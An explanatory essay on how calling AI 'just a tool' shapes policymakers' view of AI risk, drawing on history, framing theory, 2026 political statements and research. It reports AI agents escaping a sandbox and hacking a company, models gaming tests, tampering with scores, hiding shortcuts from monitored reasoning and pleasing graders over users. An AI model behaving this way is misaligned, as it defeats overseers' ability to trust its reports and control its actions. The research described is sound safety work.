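# How the "just a tool" framing shapes which AI risks policymakers see

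## What does it mean to say that AI is just a tool?

The "just a tool" framing describes artificial intelligence (AI) as passive software that does what people direct it to do, which makes those people responsible for the good or harm that follows. Pope Leo XIV (2025) gave a typical version in *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference*, writing to a meeting on AI and corporate governance in Rome that AI is "above all else a tool" and that tools take much of their ethical force from the intentions of the people who use them. Critics think this framing leads policymakers to look for danger only in what users do and overlook danger that starts inside the systems. Other critics worry more about the rival description of AI as an agent with goals, since a company can blame the agent when something goes wrong.

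A sentence like Leo's can convey at least three claims. The descriptive claim is that AI has no aims of its own. The causal claim is that some person directed whatever an AI system does. The responsibility claim, which is moral and legal, is that people must answer for the results. Leo XIV states none of these outright. He only implies that AI has no aims, and his phrase "much of" leaves room for other sources of ethical force. But all three claims are true of a hammer, and the comparison encourages people to assume that all three are true of AI.

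A person can accept the responsibility claim while rejecting the causal one. Suppose a firm tells an AI system to cut its data storage bill, and the system deletes the firm's only backups, which nobody had mentioned. Nobody directed the deletion, but the firm still owes its customers an explanation and probably compensation, much as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite they never ordered.

Officials often need only the responsibility claim. In *Institute of Public Administration Australia ACT*, a speech published by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, an assistant minister compared the excuse "AI wrote it, not me" to saying a dog ate the homework, and told public servants, "You are accountable for AI errors." Such errors are presumably things the public servant did not ask for. The rule would have little point if AI systems only ever did what people directed.

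Leo took the phrase from his predecessor. In *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, Francis (2024) told the G7 leaders that AI is above all a tool whose benefits and harms depend on its use. He compared it to the flint knives that early humans used both to cut hides and to kill each other. But a knife is under its user's control, he said, whereas AI, if people design it this way, can "make choices independent of the person" to reach its goal. Advanced AI would not be fully under the control of its users or its programmers, so he concluded that humans must keep the power to decide and that states should ban lethal autonomous weapons. Francis thus called AI a tool but denied the causal claim, and that denial led him to press the responsibility claim harder. A year later, Leo XIV quoted the phrase without the qualification. He warned about people misusing AI for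 selfish gain or to foment conflict, and about AI's effects on the young and on humanity's grasp of truth, but did not mention systems that make their own choices. One short message is thin evidence about how anybody thinks, but it does show how easily people can repeat the word "tool" without its caveats.

The causal claim also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that everything an AI system does traces back to human decisions, because people built it, trained it and switched it on. This is true, and hardly anyone disputes it. The strong reading is that some person chose the particular thing the system did. People who defend the tool framing can infer the strong reading from the weak one without noticing, and whether that inference is sound depends on how developers make these systems.

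### From training to agents

A language model is a program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. Developers feed the network passages of text and have it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A training algorithm measures the error and adjusts each number slightly to make the right token more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the network has picked up grammar, many facts and the habits of many kinds of writer, because all of these help it predict what comes next.

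After this stage, the model can continue text but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. The reward may be based on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, or on an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

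Developers choose the training data, the scoring method and when to stop training. They do not write the rules the model uses to reach an answer, and they can recover only fragments of those rules from the trained model's parameters. This is the main difference from ordinary software, in which people write each instruction. It also allows specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal measure of success while defeating its purpose, and learned goals, which are aims that training produces whether or not anyone wanted them.

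A model on its own only returns text. An AI agent is a model inside a loop. An ordinary program hands the model a task and a list of permitted actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending an email. The model outputs text that names an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to what the model has in front of it, and the model names the next action. This goes on until the model signals that it has finished or until some limit stops it. A person may type one sentence at the start, and hundreds of actions may follow that no person picked. People still set the task, the permissions and the amount of supervision, so the weak causal claim survives intact. The strong one looks doubtful for most of the individual steps. ("Agent" in this sense names a kind of product. Using the word commits nobody to the view that the system wants anything.)

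### The dispute before language models

The causal claim is older than electronic computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". This was a fair description of a machine designed to work through punched cards one after another.

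Alan Turing answered Lovelace's objection in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out what his own instructions implied. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Writing instructions is therefore different from foreseeing their results, though a defender of Lovelace could still say that the instructions were Turing's. Turing gave a more fundamental reply near the end of the paper, where he proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. He remarked that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which also describes present-day training surprisingly well. He thought this ignorance made it strange to claim that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

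Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), raised a different problem in *Science* in 1960. If people start a machine that acts too fast for them to interrupt, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The harm comes when the machine pursues the purpose a person gave it, but that purpose differs from what the person meant. Wiener's warning therefore applies even if the descriptive claim is true and the machine has no aims beyond those people gave it.

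Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program learned from its own games and was one of Wiener's examples, published a rebuttal in *Science* the same year. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from those by the programmer's rules. This seems right as a statement of the weak causal claim, but it doesn't answer Wiener's point, because the problem lies in the intentions that the machine derives by following those rules.

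In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group that feared highly capable AI with the wrong goals. He argued that the group had neglected the distinction between two ways of designing AI, "tool AI" and "agent AI". Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but agent AI then carries out the action, while tool AI reports it to a person, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. His example of tool AI was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow them. Karnofsky thought a large part of the danger would disappear if developers could get most of the benefit of AI from tool AI.

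Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that route-finding is a misleadingly easy case because a driver can judge a route by looking at it. A plan for a new medicine or an economy has too many consequences to list, so the system has to choose which to show, and to choose well it needs an accurate account of what its readers care about. Supplying that account was a large part of the problem the institute already worried about. In 2016, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued on economic grounds that a system that must wait for a person to approve each step will lose to one that acts on its own, so even developers who prefer tools face pressure to sell agents.

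Karnofsky's definition is useful because it makes "tool" a property of a system's design, which some systems have and others lack. A chatbot that answers a question about storage costs is a tool in his sense, but the same model running in a loop with permission to delete files is not. Public figures who say that AI is a tool rarely mean anything this specific, and if they did, their claim would be false of many products now on sale.

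### What a frame brings forward

The standard account of framing, from the communication scholar Robert Entman, helps explain how a word could affect what policymakers notice. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Frames do up to four things: they define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. In his example, the Cold War frame in American news, the problem was a foreign civil war, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgment was that they were guilty of atheistic aggression, and the remedy was American support for the other side.

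The two ways of talking about AI fill in the four parts quite differently.

| | Tool framing | Agent framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People use AI maliciously or carelessly, or the product is faulty | AI systems pursue something their developers or users did not intend |
| Cause | A user's intention or mistake; sometimes a defect | What training produced, together with the freedom to act |
| Moral judgment | Blame falls on whoever directed the system | Blame falls on developers who released what they could not control, or slides onto the system |
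| Remedy | Penalties for misuse, training for users, product standards | Tests before release, limits on autonomy, reliable means of stopping a system |
| Risks brought forward | Misuse and user error | Misalignment and loss of control |

Real statements seldom contain every element of a frame, and Entman did not expect them to. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from Britain's Prime Minister's Office, reports Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. That principle offers a remedy without ascribing goals to AI, but it makes sense only if people could lose control of AI, which is not a concern with a tool like a hammer.

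The tool framing is most attractive in the table's row on moral judgment. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research on the blog *Making Science Public*, describes a 2025 paper on radiology by Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch. They argue that calling an AI system an "assistant" or "ally" makes it easier for responsibility to shift away from the doctor, while calling it a "tool" keeps responsibility with the doctor.

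What a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. Entman's example is the debate in the United States before the 1991 war with Iraq, in which political leaders argued over whether to go to war now or to try sanctions first and probably go to war later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait lay outside the frame, so journalists did not treat it as news, few people came to support it, and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. If the tool framing works the same way, policymakers would never see a proposal to test for misalignment, rather than see one and reject it.

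The claim that calling AI a tool changes which risks policymakers see needs evidence. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, since readers bring their own ideas. His best-known evidence for strong effects is an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 people. When one option was worded to say that 200 people would be saved, 72 percent chose it; when it was worded to say that 400 people would die, 22 percent did. Both wordings describe the same outcome, whereas "tool" and "agent" make different claims about the world. Someone who changes their mind on hearing one rather than the other may simply have learned something, or been misinformed. Only a few experiments have varied the wording about AI itself. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) adds that scholars define "frame" in several incompatible ways, which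 can lead them to credit frames with effects that the underlying theory does not support.

### Fifty-five analogies and five stages

"Tool" and "agent" are two of the 55 analogies for AI that the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He noted what each brings to policymakers' attention and sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has.

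Maas lists "tool" among the terms for how people relate to AI. It emphasizes that AI is not a subject, which leaves questions of reliability and engineering. "Agent" is among the terms for how AI works. It emphasizes responsiveness to goals and incentives, and the problem, familiar from economics, of getting someone who acts on another person's behalf to serve that person's interests. Because the two terms describe different things, a speaker can consistently use both, as Francis more or less did. Maas also lists "optimization process", which draws attention to the risk that a system optimizes for the wrong target and discourages reading human traits into its behavior. Policymakers could therefore take misalignment seriously without ever calling AI an agent.

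Maas argues more broadly that a metaphor can affect policy at five stages. It can shape the technology itself, for example. In the early 1950s, Soviet ideologues attacked cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and the prevailing view in Soviet science came to be that computers were "tools to think with", not "thinking machines". The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognize the label "AI" until 1987. This is the closest thing to a historical test of the tool framing, though the political campaign probably mattered more than the phrase, which may have been a result of the campaign.

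Metaphors can also influence which academic disciplines study a technology, what methods they use, and, later, what gets onto the regulatory agenda. Maas reports that campaigners won bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines partly by emphasizing the injuries they cause, but had less success with "killer robots". A frightening label evidently doesn't guarantee a ban.

Once an issue is on the agenda, the metaphor affects which policies seem natural. Lawmakers who think of AI as a product will turn to product safety law, which according to Maas fails to address risks that arise during development. This is a serious omission for misalignment, which would begin during training. Maas does not think the metaphor's influence is overwhelming. In a 2011 study he cites, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" were more likely to favor law-and-order responses than people who read of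 it as a "virus", but a majority of each group favored them. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) makes the stronger claim that metaphors for AI are so powerful that it can be hard to discuss the subject in other terms.

The last stage is legislation and the courts, where judges often handle a new technology by likening it to an old one. American law shields online services from liability for content that their users post. If a court decides that a chatbot resembles a search engine, the company behind it may get some of that protection, but if the court decides that the chatbot creates content, the company may be liable for what it produces. Comparing the chatbot to a familiar tool helps the company because, as with the radiologist, it places responsibility on the person using the system.

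## Who calls AI a tool, and what do they use the phrase to argue?

A company facing a lawsuit has an obvious reason to compare its chatbot to a tool. Outside the courts, some people call AI a tool to defend the special standing of human beings, and others to insist that people keep control of it. Critics of the tool framing worry more that it is used to reassure the public that AI needs little regulation. But two of the most prominent people who offered such reassurance in the fall of 2026 seem not to have used the word "tool".

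### Reassurance

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use to train and run their models. In October 2026, he said that AI is "completely in our control" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*). Three months earlier, in the Hugging Face incident, AI agents belonging to OpenAI had escaped from their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huang did not dispute this, but said that stronger containment and monitoring would have prevented every incident so far. He compared the problem to the early internet, when clicking on a website could infect a computer with a virus. Browsers solved that by isolating each website, and Huang wants developers to isolate AI agents in secure containers in the same way.

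None of this requires the descriptive claim that AI has no aims, or the causal claim that some person directed whatever the agents did. Huang's remedy makes more sense if nobody directed the break-in, since the point of a container is to stop a program from doing things its owner doesn't want. He relies on a rather demanding form of the responsibility claim, that the company that ran the agents is at fault if better containment would have prevented an incident. "We should not accept any of them," he said of AI cybersecurity incidents. On this point Huang, the optimist, held a stricter standard than Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had told *Vanity Fair* earlier that month that we might have to accept "some bad things happening" to get the good that people will do with AI.

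The browser comparison is incomplete because a website needs almost nothing from the rest of the computer, which lets a browser isolate it, whereas people buy an AI agent to give it access to their files, email and money. Huang said a container would keep agents from doing damage beyond what they have permission to reach, but an agent told to cut a storage bill can delete the only backups while staying within its permissions. A container also has to withstand the system inside it, and OpenAI's agents started out in one. Huang's position therefore covers misuse, careless security and agents that exceed their permissions, but mostly leaves out harm within those permissions and systems capable enough to defeat their containers.

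Huang's objection to the gloomier forecasts is mostly about evidence. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes a podcast interview of September 23 in which Ezra Klein asked him about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that there is a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing societal collapse. Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions do harm, for example by scaring young people away from college. Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", so the two men partly agree about the evidence. But the lack of a well-founded probability is no reason to think the risk is low. Huang's phrase "completely in our control" is also a forecast if he means it to cover the systems that companies will build next year.

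None of these quotations contains the word "tool." At an Nvidia conference in Washington in October 2025, Huang had told the audience that AI is not a tool but work, because earlier software was something workers used and AI can use the software itself. This is a good pitch for Nvidia, since businesses spend far more on labor than on software. Nvidia also has a lot to lose from a slowdown. Garfinkle (2026), in *Jensen Huang on agents gone rogue and AI doomers*, puts its value at more than $5 trillion and notes that in September it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, for almost $13 billion.

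Donald Trump went much further than Huang. On September 14, 2026, he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and added "all other things bad" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). The same day, he phoned Huang during Huang's live interview at a technology conference and assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

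Trump didn't call AI a tool in these remarks either. He denied the danger and accused the people who warn about it of a conspiracy that pleases only China. He didn't need any of the three claims, because he made no argument about what AI is or who directs it. In one respect, his denial dismisses more than the tool framing does. Someone who sees AI as a tool can still worry about people misusing it, but Trump's "all other things bad" presumably includes misuse. But he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration had already stopped the AI company Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things, so he apparently did see something to guard against. Basu attributes his stance to politics, citing a race with China, a building boom in data centers, a rising stock market and an expert class telling the president no.

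These remarks weaken the case that the word "tool" causes official complacency. Huang and Trump speak so often that one of them may well have used the word somewhere, but their interests and politics are enough to explain what they said that fall.

### A tool and not a person

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published on January 28, 2025, calls AI "a tool, not a person" in a passage about people who can no longer tell whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. The note attributes part of the confusion to AI practitioners, who often describe their systems in human terms, and warns that children who grow up with chatbots may come to see teachers as mere dispensers of information. The phrase distinguishes AI from people, but it doesn't rule out AI that pursues goals, as a chess program pursues checkmate.

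Much of the note's argument depends on the responsibility claim. The note argues that only humans are moral agents, so human decision-makers must bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made using AI, and someone must be accountable at each stage. It also accepts the part of the descriptive claim about inner life, denying that AI can think, feel empathy or follow a conscience.

The Vatican's note calls AI a tool but still warns about loss of control, which is a reason to doubt that the word keeps policymakers from seeing that risk. The note says that developers design AI to "make certain choices autonomously" and that it finds solutions its programmers did not foresee. It also says that AI systems sometimes follow paths humans cannot reconstruct, and that people's ability to control them "may effectively diminish" as the systems get better at learning on their own.

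The same paragraph of the note still leaves a gap. It says that AI systems, however unpredictable their methods, "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". This is false if training can produce a goal that nobody assigned. An official who believed it would sensibly ask whether developers had assigned good goals, but would see no reason to test whether a system had acquired different ones. The official would therefore overlook this kind of misalignment, even while considering loss of control.

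The Vatican doesn't sell AI, but its teaching that human beings are made in the image of God gives it a reason to draw a sharp line between people and machines, whatever machines turn out to be able to do. But it doesn't treat AI as a neutral instrument. In its note on AI, the Vatican says that technological products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners, users and regulators, and it objects to a few powerful companies controlling the main applications of AI.

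Unlike the Vatican, Anoush Margaryan contrasts tools with agents in *AI is not an agent* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute's website. Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, wrote it as a visiting fellow at the institute. Margaryan was responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said on television that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and that it could take power away from people. Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that machines cannot currently do these things.

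Harari and Margaryan seem to be arguing about different things. Harari's worry requires only that AI systems make important decisions that people fail to check or cannot reverse. A system could make such decisions without reflecting on itself, just as Norbert Wiener's machine could carry out the wrong purpose without having a will. Some items on Margaryan's list are also matters of degree. An AI agent that drafts a plan, detects that a step has failed and tries another way is doing something like forethought and self-regulation. Whether it really has them depends on whether those words imply a conscious mind. Regulators probably don't need to settle this, since the agent would do the same damage either way.

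The essay also shifts from what AI is to what it ought to be. Its title simply describes AI, but Margaryan defines the tool view as holding that AI "should remain firmly under human control". The word "should" would be unnecessary if AI could only ever be a tool.

The risks Margaryan focuses on are dependence on AI, loss of privacy and autonomy, companies exploiting people's attention, and damage to human relationships. These are serious, and several of them can arise when a system works exactly as its maker intended. The essay puts fears of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under a different heading, "AI as competitor", which it associates with longtermism and transhumanism, two outlooks with strong backing in the technology industry. Readers learn something about who holds these fears, but not whether the fears are justified.

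### Wanting AI to stay a tool

On the day of Trump's posts, Microsoft opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft set of rules for the models it builds itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) gives the main idea as AI that is always "subordinate to and in service of humanity". Under the draft, the models must not conceal what they do, expand their goals beyond what operators request, or resist correction or shutdown by authorized people. Any AI systems they delegate work to must operate under limits at least as strict. Users cannot override the bans on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

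Ordinary tools don't need a code of conduct, but Microsoft has drafted one for AI. Its word "subordinate" describes someone in a chain of command, and its rule against resisting shutdown is only worth writing if a system might resist. Microsoft is open about that possibility. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the company as saying that recent hacking campaigns by AI agents prove "there's no time to waste". The draft predicts that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks within the next decade, and says controlling them is "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced" (quoted in *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*, MediaPost, 2026).

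Microsoft thus treats the descriptive and causal claims as a specification. It wants to build systems that have no goals beyond those people give them and do only what people direct, but it does not claim that it already has. This position leaves room for the risks of misuse, misalignment and loss of control. Microsoft is not yet using the code in training and plans to have a revised version guide its models from 2027. The specification will be hard to meet because the rules will then have to reach the models through training, which is also where unwanted goals come from.

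British prime minister Andy Burnham made a similar demand to a parliamentary committee on November 30, 2026, calling for humans to keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants countries to agree on four guardrails. One is that AI "does what we want" and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

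The day before, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had sent Burnham a letter. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes them as saying that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Burnham is therefore asking for something his own advisers do not know how to guarantee. His office's announcement does use the phrase "AI tools", but for the systems that probably made possible a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The word suits that case, because people presumably chose the target. Burnham evidently had no trouble treating AI, in the same appearance, as both an instrument of attackers and something that people could lose control of.

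In Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Burnham offers Britain to the United Nations as an "honest broker" for global AI standards. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Burnham has his own interest in the offer, because American and Chinese companies lead AI development and Britain would gain influence if other countries adopted standards that its institute helped to write.

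Anyone who insists that people keep control of AI concedes that people could lose control, but may not think this is likely or have a view about how it would happen. People might hand over too many decisions for convenience, which is close to Margaryan's worry about dependence, or a system might act against its instructions. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* covers both possibilities. Its signers want humans to choose whether and how to delegate decisions, as well as off-switches and a ban on designs that resist shutdown.

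People who share this demand can still disagree about whether to build superintelligence. The declaration would prohibit its development until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Microsoft has set up a team to build it. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* promises advanced AI "within limits" and rejects "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". That aim may be sincere, but it also lets Microsoft warn about superintelligence while presenting its own version as the safe one.

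### Warning about agents while selling them

Other AI companies are in a similar position. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. According to ABC News, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of "taking over the entire internet". Anthropic sells agents itself. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, Garfinkle reports, and it was rumored to be preparing to go public. Altman, who had told a Senate hearing in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", endorsed Amodei's call. A few weeks later he warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from open-source models, which compete with OpenAI's.

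A cynic would say that such warnings advertise how powerful the products are and invite rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Altman's remark about open-source models fits this reading well, since he made it only months after OpenAI's own agents had done the hacking. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the elections and to competition from open-source AI.

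Trump mockingly asked why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that could bankrupt them, but this is also a fair question for anyone cynical about those leaders' motives. Stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay at the prospect of a slower AI buildout, and a company hoping to sell shares would not normally welcome that.

Financial interests help explain why Huang reassures and why Amodei might exaggerate, but both men would have those interests whether or not AI was dangerous. Huang told Nolan that people who believe the technology could end civilization "really ought to stop working on it". This criticizes their conduct, but their forecast could be right even if the criticism is fair. The companies usually answer that if they stopped, less careful rivals would carry on.

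## How can a trained system end up doing what nobody asked for?

What Huang and Amodei stand to gain has no bearing on whether the causal claim is true. In its strong form, the claim is that some person chose the particular thing an AI system did. Whether that is true depends largely on what happens during reinforcement learning.

### When the score and the intention differ

Suppose a developer wants a model that writes working code. The developer collects programming tasks, each with automated tests. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it fails any. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that task, then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

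The developer's intention affects this process only through the tests. An attempt might pass because the code works, or because the code recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Both kinds of attempt earn a reward of 1, so the algorithm makes both more probable. If the second kind becomes dominant, the result is specification gaming.

An example with invented numbers shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the tasks are hard, so honest solutions pass the tests 20 percent of the time, while the shortcut passes 90 percent. The model starts by taking the shortcut in 5 percent of its attempts. Each round of training multiplies each strategy's share by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent. In the first round, the shortcut's 5 becomes 4.5 and the honest strategy's 95 becomes 19, so the shortcut's share rises to 4.5 out of 23.5, or about 19 percent.

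| | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass the tests | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| After round 1 | 19% | 33% | 16% |
| After round 2 | 52% | 56% | 10% |
| After round 3 | 83% | 78% | 3% |
| After round 4 | 96% | 87% | 1% |

Nobody asked for the shortcut or chose it at any step. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it climb from 24 to 87 percent and might reasonably think training was going well, although the model now solves almost none of the tasks without using the shortcut.

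Each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 4.5, the ratio of the two pass rates, so a model that began by taking it once in 1,000 attempts would use it most of the time after five rounds. But if the model never takes the shortcut, its share stays at zero. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that rewards act only on behavior the model tries. The developer can reverse the process by fixing the tests. If the shortcut passed only 10 percent of the time, its odds would halve with every round.

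Real training is messier than this because strategies overlap, progress is noisy, and developers look for shortcuts they know about. But the multiplication rule is plausible. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives "replicator-like dynamics" from the mathematics of reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The term comes from an equation that biologists use for competing types in a population. The more an attempt's advantage exceeds a benchmark, the more strongly training reinforces it. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the research group Geodesic gets similar rich-get-richer behavior from a simple model. The group therefore studies the tendencies an AI model already has when heavy reinforcement learning begins.

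Language models do find such loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments with small flaws in the scoring. Models trained in them learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, to overclaim that their answers were correct, to copy text that automatic metrics scored highly, and to alter a score field that the researchers had left exposed. In some cases the ordinary performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common, as in the table. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove. The researchers added the flaws on purpose, so their results don't show how often commercial training contains flaws like these.

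Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and penalizing reasoning that mentions a shortcut can hide shortcuts without preventing them. Google analyzed a small run, not part of any production model, in which training had acted on the written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61 percent rarer, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

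A defender of the tool framing can reasonably reply that the developer chose the tests and the model satisfied them, so in a sense the model did exactly what the developer directed. Arthur Samuel might have said the same about his checkers program. On this view, the Vatican's statement that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned is also true, provided that the assigned goal is the measure and not what the developer meant by it. But a defender who argues this way gives up the strong causal claim, because the developer chose the tests but not the shortcut. The argument also applies only to cases where the measure is at fault.

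### The right reward and the wrong aim

A system can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The learned aim fits every situation the system was trained on but leads to unintended behavior in new ones.

The classic demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues on experiments with simple game-playing agents. In one game, CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, which is the reward a designer who wanted the coin would choose. During training, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to get there competently. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent would run past it to the end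 of the level.

The agent had never earned a point for reaching the end without the coin. But in every training level, getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end had required the same moves, so pursuing either goal earned the same reward. Nobody had assigned the second goal, even by mistake, and the Vatican's statement leaves out this kind of case.

Variety in training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels, the agent was less likely to miss it later. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of each level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels after training and came to pursue the coin, although it received no information there about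 its reward.

To use variety, the developer has to guess which two aims might conflict. This is easy for a coin and a wall, at least in hindsight. In another of the 2022 experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem. Langosco and colleagues pointed out that this counts as a failure only if the designer wanted lines. A designer who wanted yellow things would be satisfied, and if the designer had never considered whether color or shape mattered, the agent would not have violated any intention.

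More recently, researchers have tried to predict which aim an agent will carry from training into new settings. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive the agents' behaviour in those environments. If this carries over to language models, developers could look for potential problems by checking which features of the training tasks stand out most.

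It is far from certain that language models would make the same mistake. Game-playing agents like the one in CoinRun start with no prior training, whereas a language model has been trained on a lot of text about what people want before reinforcement learning begins. It might therefore be much better at distinguishing the intended goal from one that merely coincided with it during training.

### Learning to please the grader

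In almost every training task, a language model's reward matches the verdict of the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The model could learn to do what users want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of these it has learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. Telling a model that its grader and its user want different things, then seeing whom it obeys, is an unreliable test because capable models often recognize it as one. One model wrote that it should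 side with users because graders would reward that.

So Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs by training them further on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy of a model got documents describing a grader that prefers one of two equally good ways of writing a list in Python, and an OpenAI leadership that prefers the other. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes the code its own grader prefers, its beliefs about the grader must be affecting what it does. Each scenario used about 4,600 documents per authority, and these described only what the grader and the leadership liked, not how AI models behave, so that the models could not simply imitate an example.

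In the preliminary experiments, a model that learned only about the grader's preferences might have inferred that users shared them and followed the grader in order to help users. Setting two authorities against each other solved this problem. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which one each model had been trained to please.

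They then applied it to successive stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between users and leadership, or between either of them and a fictional European law, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

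In one test of honesty, the model has promised a supervisor something and can finish its work only by breaking the promise. An early stage of o3 broke the promise 40 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late stage, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

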